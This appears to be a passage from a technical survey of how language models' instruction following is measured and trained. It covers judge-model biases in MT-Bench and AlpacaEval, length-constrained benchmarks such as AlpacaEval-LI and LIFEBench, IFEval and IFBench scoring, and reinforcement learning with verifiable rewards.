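MT-Bench is much smaller, with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. GPT-4 marks the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of the 160 marks. There is no baseline model, so a new model can be tested without comparing it with others.

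Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's judgments could replace people's. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers from six models, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On first turns, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if its choices are close to the majority view. Suppose each expert picks the majority's answer 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, while a judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with any one expert 90% of the time.

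Leaving out ties also makes GPT-4 look like a better judge. It removes more than a third of the votes in the comparison between GPT-4 and the experts, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When ties were included and these inconsistent verdicts were counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%.

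Agreement also depends on how close the two models are in quality. GPT-4 and the experts almost always agreed when one model was far better than the other, but agreement fell to about 70% when the models were close, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People choosing between current assistants are usually comparing models of similar quality, so the 85% figure probably overstates the agreement they can expect.

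These figures come from GPT-4 choosing between two answers, whereas MT-Bench scores come from GPT-4 grading one answer at a time. When Zheng and colleagues converted those grades into choices between answers, GPT-4's agreement with experts on first turns was again 85% with ties excluded, and it was 60% with ties included.

### Biases in judging whole answers

A judge can prefer an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75.0%. This was a hard test, since even people may see no difference between such answers. Position bias is the easiest bias to deal with. AlpacaEval randomises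 the order of the answers, so the bias cancels out on average. A stricter method is to count a win only if the verdict holds in both orders. Scoring answers individually avoids the problem.

Length is more complicated because longer answers often contain more information. To separate padding from content, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy before the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only two (8.7%).

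GPT-4 can still favour longer answers when the additional text carries information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into how acceptable it is, for instance whether it is logical and consistent, and how much information it contains, which they estimate from how unpredictable the text is. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, an answer pasted three times lost to the original, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details. But detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones. A prompt asking for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.00% to 70.16%. The same prompt raised Llama 3 70B's win rate from 34.32% to 56.50%, above that of GPT-4 Turbo without the prompt.

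So this judge mostly rewards information, and length is a side effect. That is reasonable for many requests. But a user who sets a length limit has already decided how much information to give up, and a judge that rewards every added fact will go against that decision. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while the human voters chose a much shorter one. When the researchers replaced the shorter answer with one about as long as its rival, GPT-4's choice matched the voters'. Their correction likewise uses a baseline answer from the same range of lengths, which avoids having to estimate what the judge would have chosen at similar lengths.

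Judges may also favour their own answers. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues thought the data too limited to establish whether judges favour themselves. Dubois and colleagues later ran AlpacaEval with three different judges, keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus judged and 45.5% when it judged itself. Self-preference can explain only part of that 13-point rise over GPT-4 Turbo's judgement, because Mistral Large also gave every other model a higher win rate against the baseline than GPT-4 Turbo did. It gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 28.9%, for example, compared with 19.3% from GPT-4 Turbo. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers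 to its own.

Some judging errors are mistakes of fact. On ten maths questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, it worked out that some books cost $100, $90 and $90, but accepted an answer that gave the total as $295. It had found the right total, $280, when it solved the problem without seeing the answers. Having GPT-4 solve each problem first and showing it that solution cut the failures to 3 in 20. A judge that accepts a wrong sum may also miss that an answer is 70 words long when the limit is 60, unless something makes it count the words.

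Judging whole answers can also fail completely. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* that constant outputs unrelated to the prompt have earned top scores on both benchmarks.

### How many constraints the prompts contain

Even a perfect judge could only reward a model for following constraints that appear in the prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that only three of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions state an explicit length limit, and it built versions of both benchmarks with added word limits. If one model won all three of these comparisons and another lost all three, but they did equally well on the rest, their win rates would differ by 0.4 percentage points, far less than the effect of asking for more detail. Other instructions may ask for a particular format or style, but the win rate doesn't show how well a model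 followed those either.

Length control doesn't fill this gap. A judge might prefer the 95-word explanation of teenage sleep to the 52-word one for its extra detail, even though the limit was 60 words. Length control estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. That removes the reward for detail, but also the difference in length that made one answer a violation. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that the user wants to compare the answers as if they had the same length.

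MT-Bench has more constraints, mostly in its second turns. A program could check some of them in an instant, such as the demand to start every sentence with the letter A. *MT Bench Plus*, a set of longer conversations built from MT-Bench's questions, gives an idea of how common such turns are. Its first six conversations include 26 of the 80 original second turns, and six of these put a definite condition on the form of the answer:

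- use only four-word sentences
- begin each sentence with the next letter of the alphabet, starting from B
- cut a headline to fewer than 10 words (and make it casual, with an advertisement in it)
- remove gendered pronouns
- put a metaphor or simile in every sentence
- give the results as JSON, a data format, with all numbers rounded

A seventh asks for an explanation "like I'm five", which specifies the audience but not the form. The other 19 mostly ask a further question, such as the area of a circle around the triangle from the first turn. All five writing questions in the sample have a condition on form in the second turn, compared with only one of the other 21 questions. If these rates held for the whole benchmark, about 13 of the 80 second turns would constrain the form of the answer. Some first turns also have constraints, such as a request to list one topic per line without any extra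 words.

These are real tests of instruction following, and several are difficult, but the judge's prompts hardly mention following instructions. The prompt GPT-4 receives for comparing two answers does include which assistant follows the user's instructions better as a criterion. The prompt for marking a single answer, which produces the MT-Bench score, lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". A version for questions with a reference solution lists correctness and helpfulness. GPT-4 can see the user's request and may well deduct marks for ignoring it, but the prompt doesn't specify how many, and the "level of detail" criterion conflicts with any request to be brief. Asking a judge about one criterion at a time would avoid these problems.

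Averaging then hides whether a model followed the constraints. Suppose a model ignores the constraint in all 13 of those second turns and loses five marks each time. Its average score falls by 65/160, or about 0.4. A model that follows every constraint but loses 1.6 marks on each of the 40 maths and coding turns gets the same score. For comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about one point apart in 2023. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single number, and suggest that later evaluations separate them. Anyone with the individual answers could tell the two models apart by checking the constrained turns.

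### Use in 2026

Both benchmarks were still around in 2026, though it is hard to say how many developers rely on them. Stanford AIMS's *MT-Bench*, an entry in an online catalogue of test data, contains GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models and the models' full answers. These data are useful for studying how judges behave, but they don't show that developers still test new models this way. GPT-4 scored within about one point of the maximum in 2023, which leaves little room to separate later models, although the catalogue lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that models have not yet reached its ceiling.

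AlpacaEval 2 has a similar problem if developers keep its original baseline, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. That model is now old, and comparisons against it may distinguish strong models as poorly as comparisons against a base model do.

At least one group has chosen another benchmark over AlpacaEval because of its judge. Kelly and colleagues train models only on text published before a chosen date, so that economists can test forecasts of events that the training data doesn't cover. ChronoGPT's developers, who had built an earlier model of this type, reported length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval. Kelly and colleagues instead compare their model with ChronoGPT on IFEval, which a program scores. They cite the AlpacaEval judge's bias toward its own answers, toward answers in certain positions and toward longer answers.

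## Adding length limits to AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench

In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University added a length limit to each of the 802 AlpacaEval instructions that didn't already have one. Their paper, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, argues that most requests don't make clear how long the answer should be. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user has a phone, a laptop or a voice assistant. A judge comparing a short answer with a long one has to guess which the user wanted, and a stated limit removes much of that guesswork.

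### How the limit and the baseline are chosen

Each new prompt opens with a sentence asking for an answer of at most N words. To choose N, the researchers collected answers to the original instruction, without a limit, from three strong models of the time (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large). They set N to the length of the shortest answer and used that answer as the baseline. The limit therefore varies by prompt, and at least one of these models has already given a full answer within it.

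A program counts the words in the tested model's answer. If the answer is over the limit, it loses automatically. Otherwise GPT-4 compares it with the baseline, seeing only the original instruction. For a prompt x with limit N, the tested answer y and the baseline answer b, the score is

score(x) = 0 if y has more than N words, and f(y, b, x) otherwise,

where f is the judge's probability that y is better, as in AlpacaEval 2. The win rate is again the average over all prompts, and the violation rate is the share of answers with more than N words. The judge never has to count.

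The researchers call this test AlpacaEval-LI, for "length-instructed". MT-Bench-LI applies the same method to MT-Bench's 80 opening questions, with three limits for each, for a total of 240 prompts. The word counter splits contractions such as "don't" in two, so an answer that is just inside the limit by a word processor's count may be over it by this one.

### Good answers that were too long

The table gives results on AlpacaEval-LI as percentages. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results do not describe current models. The first column shows how often a model's answers exceeded the limits when it was not told about them.

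| Model | Over the limit, not told | Over the limit, told | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1 | 49.3 | 29.2 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8 | 37.0 | 32.9 | 52 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2 | 10.2 | 38.5 | 43 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6 | 7.0 | 22.5 | 24 |
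| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 84.8 | 28.2 | 11.3 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B, base model | – | 62.6 | 0.6 | 2 |

The last column follows from the others. An overlong answer can't win, so every win comes from an answer within the limit, and

win rate within the limit = win rate / (1 − violation rate).

Among responses within the length limit, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was about 58% (29.2/50.7) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's was about 24% (22.5/93.0). GPT-4 Turbo wrote much better answers but broke the limit seven times as often. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall win rate in the table because it wrote fairly good answers and usually kept them within the limit.

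Without a length limit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers averaged 303 words, and 88.6% of them would have been too long. With the limit in the prompt, the average fell to 145 words, so a tendency to write short answers doesn't explain the model's low violation rate.

The last column compares writing quality fairly only if the prompts on which each model kept to the limit are about equally hard, and they may not be. GPT-4 Turbo broke limits most often when they were above 200 words, so its compliant answers come disproportionately from prompts with short limits. But this can't explain the whole gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the equivalent of about 180 wins. Even if all of them had come on the roughly 407 prompts where GPT-4 Turbo complied, it would have won only 44% of those.

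### A low violation rate without an answer

Violation rate alone can be a misleading measure of instruction following. On MT-Bench-LI, the base model Llama-3-8B broke 27.9% of the length limits, while GPT-4 Turbo broke 44.2%. But the base model's win rate was only 2.3%, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, and even among its answers within the limit, it won only about 3%.

A violation rate counts any short text as a success, whether or not it answers the request. The same base model broke 71.6% of the limits on AlpacaEval-LI, where its outputs averaged 1,935 words, compared with 185 on the other test. The researchers used slightly different sampling settings for the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. Because the rate changed so much, it probably reflects when the base model happened to stop, and is little evidence of whether the limit affected its output. The violation rate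 is informative only for models that usually answer the request, and it needs to be read alongside a measure of quality.

### Weaknesses of the design

The models that supply the baselines also take the test, and the first column of the table shows roughly how often each one supplied the baseline. Mistral Large's unrestricted answers exceeded the limit 49.7% of the time, so its own answer was the shortest for the other half of the prompts. Claude 3 Opus supplied about 42% of the baselines and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo about 9%, with a few ties. Because Mistral Large had to stay within the length of its own unrestricted answer on half the prompts, its violation rate of 17.6% is probably lower than it would be with baselines from other models. The comparison between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the April version of GPT-4 Turbo doesn't have this problem, since neither supplied any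 baselines.

The baseline is also exactly as long as the limit allows, so no answer within the limit can be longer. A judge that rates more detailed answers higher will therefore tend to favour the baseline. This may be why Mistral Large won only 35% of the comparisons in which it kept to the limit, although about half of its opponents were its own earlier answers.

An answer one word over the limit loses automatically, just like one that is a thousand words over. This rule suits a product field that cuts off extra text, but it is too strict when a user asks for "about a paragraph". The violation rate also doesn't count answers that are too short. A ten-word reply to a request with a 200-word limit is compliant, though it would probably lose to a baseline that used all 200 words.

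### Training on reversed preferences

Ordinary preference data does little to train a model to follow length limits, because the prompts rarely contain them and people tend to prefer longer answers. To address this, the researchers developed Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), which creates new training pairs by adding length limits to the prompts of existing ones.

Suppose a labeler preferred the 95-word explanation of teenage sleep to the 52-word one when the prompt had no length limit. LIFT makes two new pairs from this. In one, the prompt allows 105 words, ten more than the longer answer, and the preference stays the same. In the other, the limit is a random number between 52 and 95, such as 60. The 95-word answer breaks this limit, so the 52-word answer becomes the preferred one. If the labeler had preferred the shorter answer, both new pairs would keep that preference.

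Both new pairs contain the same two answers, and which one is preferred depends only on the length limit. To learn this pattern, a model has to use the number in the prompt rather than always write less.

The researchers applied LIFT to 3,200 pairs of human-written answers. They dropped 223 pairs whose answers differed by fewer than ten words and made 5,954 new pairs from the rest. They then trained several Llama models on both the old and new pairs using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without a separate reward model.

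Llama-2-70B base trained with ordinary DPO broke the length limit on 65.8% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts and won 4.6% of its comparisons. With LIFT, it broke the limit on 7.1% and won 13.6%. Nearly all of this gain came from obeying the limit, since the win rate among answers within the limit was about 13% with ordinary DPO and 15% with LIFT.

The average lengths show that LIFT taught the model to respond to the limit. The model trained with ordinary DPO averaged 211 words without a limit and 216 with one. For a variant of DPO that penalises long answers in general, the averages were 187 and 178. The LIFT model went from 220 words to 151. When the researchers shrank every limit in steps, down to a tenth of its original size, the LIFT model still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the ordinary model eventually broke almost all.

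Training on good examples alone was not enough to make a model follow length limits reliably. In the 2025 version of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a Llama-2-70B-Chat model trained only on preferred answers to prompts with limits broke 50.5% of them. After DPO on the LIFT pairs, it broke 2.7%. An example shows a suitable answer, but it doesn't show that exceeding the limit makes a good answer bad.

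The 2025 version also tests minimum word limits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct broke 18.0% of these, and a LIFT-trained version broke 3.2%. Training on maximum word limits also improved compliance with sentence limits, though only 22 test prompts had them.

LIFT may slightly reduce a model's general performance. The researchers report no loss on ordinary AlpacaEval, and Llama-2-70B-Chat's raw win rate was about the same with DPO (12.6%) and LIFT (12.9%). But its length-controlled win rate was lower with LIFT (20.5%, against 23.3% with DPO), as was its MT-Bench score on maths, coding and reasoning (4.70, against 5.03).

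### Exact lengths and long answers

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of lengths. Its 360 tasks, in English and Chinese, include questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task appears with ten target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), each given as an exact length, a maximum or a minimum, which makes 10,800 prompts.

LIFEBench gives partial credit for near misses. Let d be the relative deviation from the target, so that d = −0.1 for an answer that is 10% too short. For exact lengths, the score is

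100 · e^(5d) if the answer is too short, and 100 · e^(−2d) if it is too long.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalize overlong answers less than short ones because a user can delete the excess. With a target of 500 words, an answer of 550 words scores 82 and one of 450 words scores 61. Penalizing overlong answers more would make more sense for a text field with a fixed size.

LIFEBench tested 26 models, and 23 of them scored below 60 on exact lengths. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4. Upper limits looked much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90. This is consistent with the high violation rates on AlpacaEval-LI, where every limit was tight by design. LIFEBench uses the same target lengths for every task, and a model that stops after 1,000 words meets a limit of "at most 8,192 words" even if it ignores the instruction.

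Scores on exact lengths fell sharply as the targets grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 81 to 37 between 256 and 2,048 words, and no model scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of answers on average ended early, refused the task or otherwise avoided the requested length.

### Why it is hard to count words while writing

A word can be one token or several, so counting tokens doesn't give the number of words. The model also writes from beginning to end, so after using 55 of the 60 words allowed, it can't go back and shorten the opening.

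Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, split the task of writing to a set length into four parts: recognising what counts as a word, counting the words, planning how many to give each part of the answer, and stopping at the right point. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Counting caused the largest errors and planning the smallest. A model can sensibly assign 20 words to each of three points and then lose track of how many it has written.

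Models counted more accurately when they wrote a running total after every word or every few words, but the interruptions led them to end the text too early. Yuan and colleagues therefore had an outside program count the words and insert the current total into the text at shrinking intervals. In a 200-word text, the totals appear after 100, 150 and 175 words. On news summaries, this reduced Llama-3.1-70B's average length error from 11.1% to 3.2% without lowering the quality score. The full method also has the model write a draft first and then rewrite it to length, so the counter may not account for all of the improvement.

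Models also give wrong word counts for their own answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to end each answer with its word count. Typically, a model that ran over a short limit reported too few words, and one that fell short of a long target reported too many. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction, whatever the true length.

Newer models find it easier to count a finished text, up to a point. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model counted lists correctly up to 317 items, with a few errors, and then began to fail within a narrow range. The limit also depends on how the list is formatted. Another model could count the letter "a" up to 89 times when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 times when section signs (§) did. A person who can count to 89 can do so with any separator, so these models seem to rely on something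 less general than human counting.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use those steps to check a draft. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer in its reasoning, counted the words and revised it if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat with short answers but failed with long ones.

### Training a model to count its own words

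Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained small open models both to hit a target length and to count what they had written. The main part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a target of c words and an answer of L words, the reward is

max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c),

so an answer of 54 or 66 words earns 0.9 when the target is 60. The training also reuses each answer by asking the model how many words it contains and teaching it the correct number. An answer that missed its target is still a good counting exercise.

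On LIFEBench prompts with targets below 4,000 words, the exact-length score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 53.8 to 70.9 with the length reward alone, and to 80.6 when the model was also trained to count. Training models to count without the reward made almost no difference to how well they kept to a length, perhaps because a model can correctly count 70 words in a text and still be unable to finish it in 60. Training on example answers lowered the score to 30.1, which fits the poor results of example-only training in the LIFT experiments.

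Zhang, Du and colleagues could also estimate an answer's length to some extent from the numbers a model computes internally at the first token. This means the model had a rough plan for the length before it had written anything. The estimates were best for the model trained with both parts.

They describe the loss in other abilities as marginal, an average of 1.45 points over four general tests. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than that on school maths, where its score fell from 82.5 to 74.5. Its score on IFEval, which covers many kinds of constraint, fell from 85.9 to 81.4, so better control of length did not make this model better at following constraints in general.

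### How models handled length limits in 2026

Recent models stay within short length limits, at least on average. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with limits from 50 to 1,000 words. At each limit, every model's answers averaged fewer words than allowed. With a limit of 50 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49 and Grok 4 averaged 36. These averages don't show how often models exceeded the limit, since answers averaging 49 words could include many of 52.

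With a 1,000-word limit, average response length ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight models wrote between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much as they did with no limit. They apparently treated "at most 1,000 words" as a sign that the user wanted a long answer. A user who sets a generous limit to be safe may therefore get a longer answer, which a violation rate would not measure.

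Models still often break long limits. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models read a packet of military planning documents and write a brief of at most 3,000 words. Eleven models broke the limit in more than half of their briefs, and seven never broke it. The table shows some of the results. A judge model assigned the quality scores using an expert-written rubric, and a perfect brief scores 1.

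| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 of 30 | 3,315 | 0.574 |
| Grok 4.6 | 25 of 30 | 3,341 | 0.540 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 | 0.514 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 | 0.485 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 | 0.371 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 2,090 | 0.340 |

The three models with the highest quality scores broke the limit in most of their briefs, much as GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. But the scoring may favour them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded only the first 3,000 words of each overlong brief, so Claude Opus 5 usually had 3,000 words to satisfy the rubric, while GPT-6 Astra had about 2,300. Under AlpacaEval-LI's rule, 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs would have lost automatically.

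A model can write well and still keep to a length limit. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than most of the 20 models and never exceeded the limit, although its briefs averaged 7,084 words when it had none. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored low, and all 30 of its briefs were too long, whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high.

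## Constraints a program can check

A verifiable constraint is one that a program can check, such as a word limit, "use exactly three bullet points" or "don't use any commas".

Scoring with a verifier involves no judge model, so a judge's preference for longer answers or for its own answers can't affect the score. A verifier also gives the same text the same verdict every time, but a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave each model identical prompts three times at temperature zero. On a sample of prompts with verifiable constraints, the three runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro disagreed on 14%, while those of Llama 3 70B were almost perfectly consistent. A small difference between two models in a single run may therefore be luck, even with an exact verifier.

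However, a program can check only surface properties of the text. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the model must give the name, location and year of the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. The answer, "John Gamgee", "London, England" and "1876" with a label for each, passes because it has only 11 words, and it would also pass if all three details were wrong. In another example, the model must repeat the request word for word and then give a funny name for a time zone. The program checks the repetition but not whether the name is funny.

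### IFEval and its four scores

Zhou and colleagues' test, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint. These cover keywords, language, length, format, capital letters, punctuation, and how an answer begins or ends. Most have a value that can vary, such as the number of words or the letter to count.

Some constraints clash when they are attached to requests at random, such as a demand for five paragraphs and a limit of fewer than 20 words. If every prompt used the same wording, a model might do well only because it knew that wording. The researchers attached one to three random constraints to each request, then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

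IFEval measures success in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model meets, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it meets every constraint.

If a model is given three prompts, with one, two and three constraints, and breaks one of the six constraints, its per-constraint rate is 5/6, or 83%, and its all-pass rate is 2/3, or 67%. A second failure lowers the per-constraint rate to 4/6, or 67%, wherever it occurs. The all-pass rate stays at 67% if both failures are in the same prompt, but drops to 33% if they are in different ones.

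*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the full counts for a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which met 647 of IFEval's 834 constraints (77.6%) and passed 380 of its 541 prompts (70.2%). The 161 failed prompts contained 187 broken constraints, so at least 135 of those prompts failed because of a single constraint. The two rates can also rank models differently. Of two other versions, both built to generate text faster, one passed 379 prompts and met 644 constraints, while the other passed 375 and met 646. These differences are too small to matter in themselves, but they show why anyone reporting an IFEval score should say which rate it is.

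Each rate also has a strict and a loose form. The strict form checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. That can seem unfair if the user asked for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model put the sentence in bold, since the asterisks that mark bold text stop it from matching. The loose form allows three changes to the answer:

- removing asterisks used for bold and italics
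- removing the first line, which might be "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, which might be "Hope it helps."

The program tries every combination of these changes, including none, which makes eight versions of the answer. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it.

This rule also accepts some answers that break the constraint. If the 95-word explanation of teenage sleep were split into two roughly equal paragraphs, deleting either one would bring it under the 60-word limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose scores as a supplement to the strict ones. Which score is more useful depends on whether a person or a program receives the answer. A person can skip "Sure, here it is:", but a program that expects pure JSON may fail on it.

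In November 2023, GPT-4 had an all-pass rate of 76.9% under the strict rule and 79.3% under the loose one. Its per-constraint rates were 83.6% and 85.4%. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, had a strict all-pass rate of 43.1%.

Scores then rose quickly, and by September 2024 most of the models that Balachandran and colleagues tested were above 75%. Instruction following was improving faster than any other language ability in their comparison. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 95.9% for GPT-5, or 519 of the 541 prompts. With only 22 failures, IFEval can hardly separate the best models, and a few badly written prompts could decide their order. GPT-5's result falls by 18.3% on IFEval++, where it has to pass ten variants of each prompt.

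### New constraints and much lower scores

A model that scores 95.9% on IFEval might be good at following constraints in general, or only at following the 25 types in that test. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second test, IFBench, to find out which. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. The researchers asked users what constraints they had tried with language models, wrote others themselves, and kept those that a short Python program could check.

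Many of these constraints are much stranger than IFEval's. One requires every Nth word to be in French, another forbids two consecutive words with the same first letter, and a third requires two statements for every question. The researchers added most of the constraints to requests from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and checked by hand that each constraint suited its request. A few prompts are complete tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7.

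*STAIF* (2026) reports all four scores on both tests for two models that did almost equally well. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Test | All-pass, strict | All-pass, loose | Per-constraint, strict | Per-constraint, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | IFEval | 87.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | IFBench | 38.7 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | IFEval | 86.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
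| DeepSeek V3.2 | IFBench | 39.7 | 43.5 | 42.3 | 46.8 |

Measured by the strict all-pass rate, GPT-4.1 fails about one in eight IFEval prompts and three in five IFBench prompts. The number of constraints can't explain the difference, because IFBench prompts have at most two and IFEval prompts have up to three.

### How much of the drop is overfitting

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its particular constraints without learning to follow others. There is some direct evidence that developers train for these constraints. Nvidia's technical report for its Nemotron-4 340B model describes training data made by combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's types of constraint.

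The researchers' training runs also show that the two scores can change independently. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 29 other types of constraint, then on the same 29 plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many IFEval types they included. In another experiment, they varied only the numbers in the constraints. For example, they trained a model on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range, so some of what a model learns is tied to particular numbers as well as to particular types.

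But IFBench is also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult constraints, and many people would fail some of them, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. Others depend on the letters in a word, which a language model doesn't receive directly because its input is split into tokens. Before extra training, the researchers' eight-billion-parameter model met 45.3% of IFBench's counting constraints but only 7.0% of those in the "words" group, which includes palindromes and words of prime length. All the constraint types in both groups were new, so novelty alone can't explain the difference.

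To measure overfitting properly, a researcher would need new constraints that are as easy as the old ones. Without them, nobody can tell how much of GPT-4.1's 49-point drop comes from the constraints being unfamiliar and how much from their being harder. OpenAI also has not published the model's training data. The evidence does indicate that a high IFEval score is a poor guide to how a model will handle constraints it wasn't trained on.

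### Training with verifiers as the reward

Verifiers can also help to train a model, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as they did for Olmo 3. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public training set and added up to six constraints to each, leaving out combinations that contradict each other. For most experiments they made between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts. An answer y to a prompt with n constraints earns

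reward(y) = v₁(y)·m₁·w₁ + … + v_n(y)·m_n·w_n,

where v_i(y) is the verifier's verdict on constraint i, and the multiplier m_i and weight w_i set how much that constraint counts.

The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a prompt has three constraints worth one point each, and the 16 answers average two points. An answer that meets all three constraints becomes more likely, and one that meets only one becomes less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

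Training on several constraints at once worked better than training on one, and using five or six helped even though neither test combines that many. Partial credit may be one reason. With a single constraint, an answer gets either full credit or none, so all 16 answers to a hard prompt often score zero.

The table shows the results in per cent. The base models have no scores from before training because they lack a chat format for the tests.

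| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, aligned | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, aligned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

An average run took about a day on eight graphics processors and lifted Tülu above GPT-4.1's all-pass rates on both tests. The gains on IFBench were at least as large as those on IFEval, although none of the training prompts came from IFBench. Training raised Tülu's score from 7.0% to 48.1% on the "words" group and from 35.2% to 64.3% on format. Its counting score rose less, from 45.3% to 53.1%, which is consistent with the trouble models have counting words.

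The base models did better on IFBench than the aligned models from the same families. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to the base models having learned to write out their reasoning before answering. The base models were also allowed about five times as many tokens per answer, so the two groups differed in starting model, reasoning and token limit.

Some of the "unseen" test constraints in IFBench closely resemble training constraints. One training constraint requires a palindrome, and a test constraint requires ten. In training, the model had to copy a passage marked out by character positions, and in the test it has to copy one marked out by word positions. A constraint to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence appears in both lists in almost the same words. The improvement on IFBench is real, but part of it comes from practice on similar constraints.

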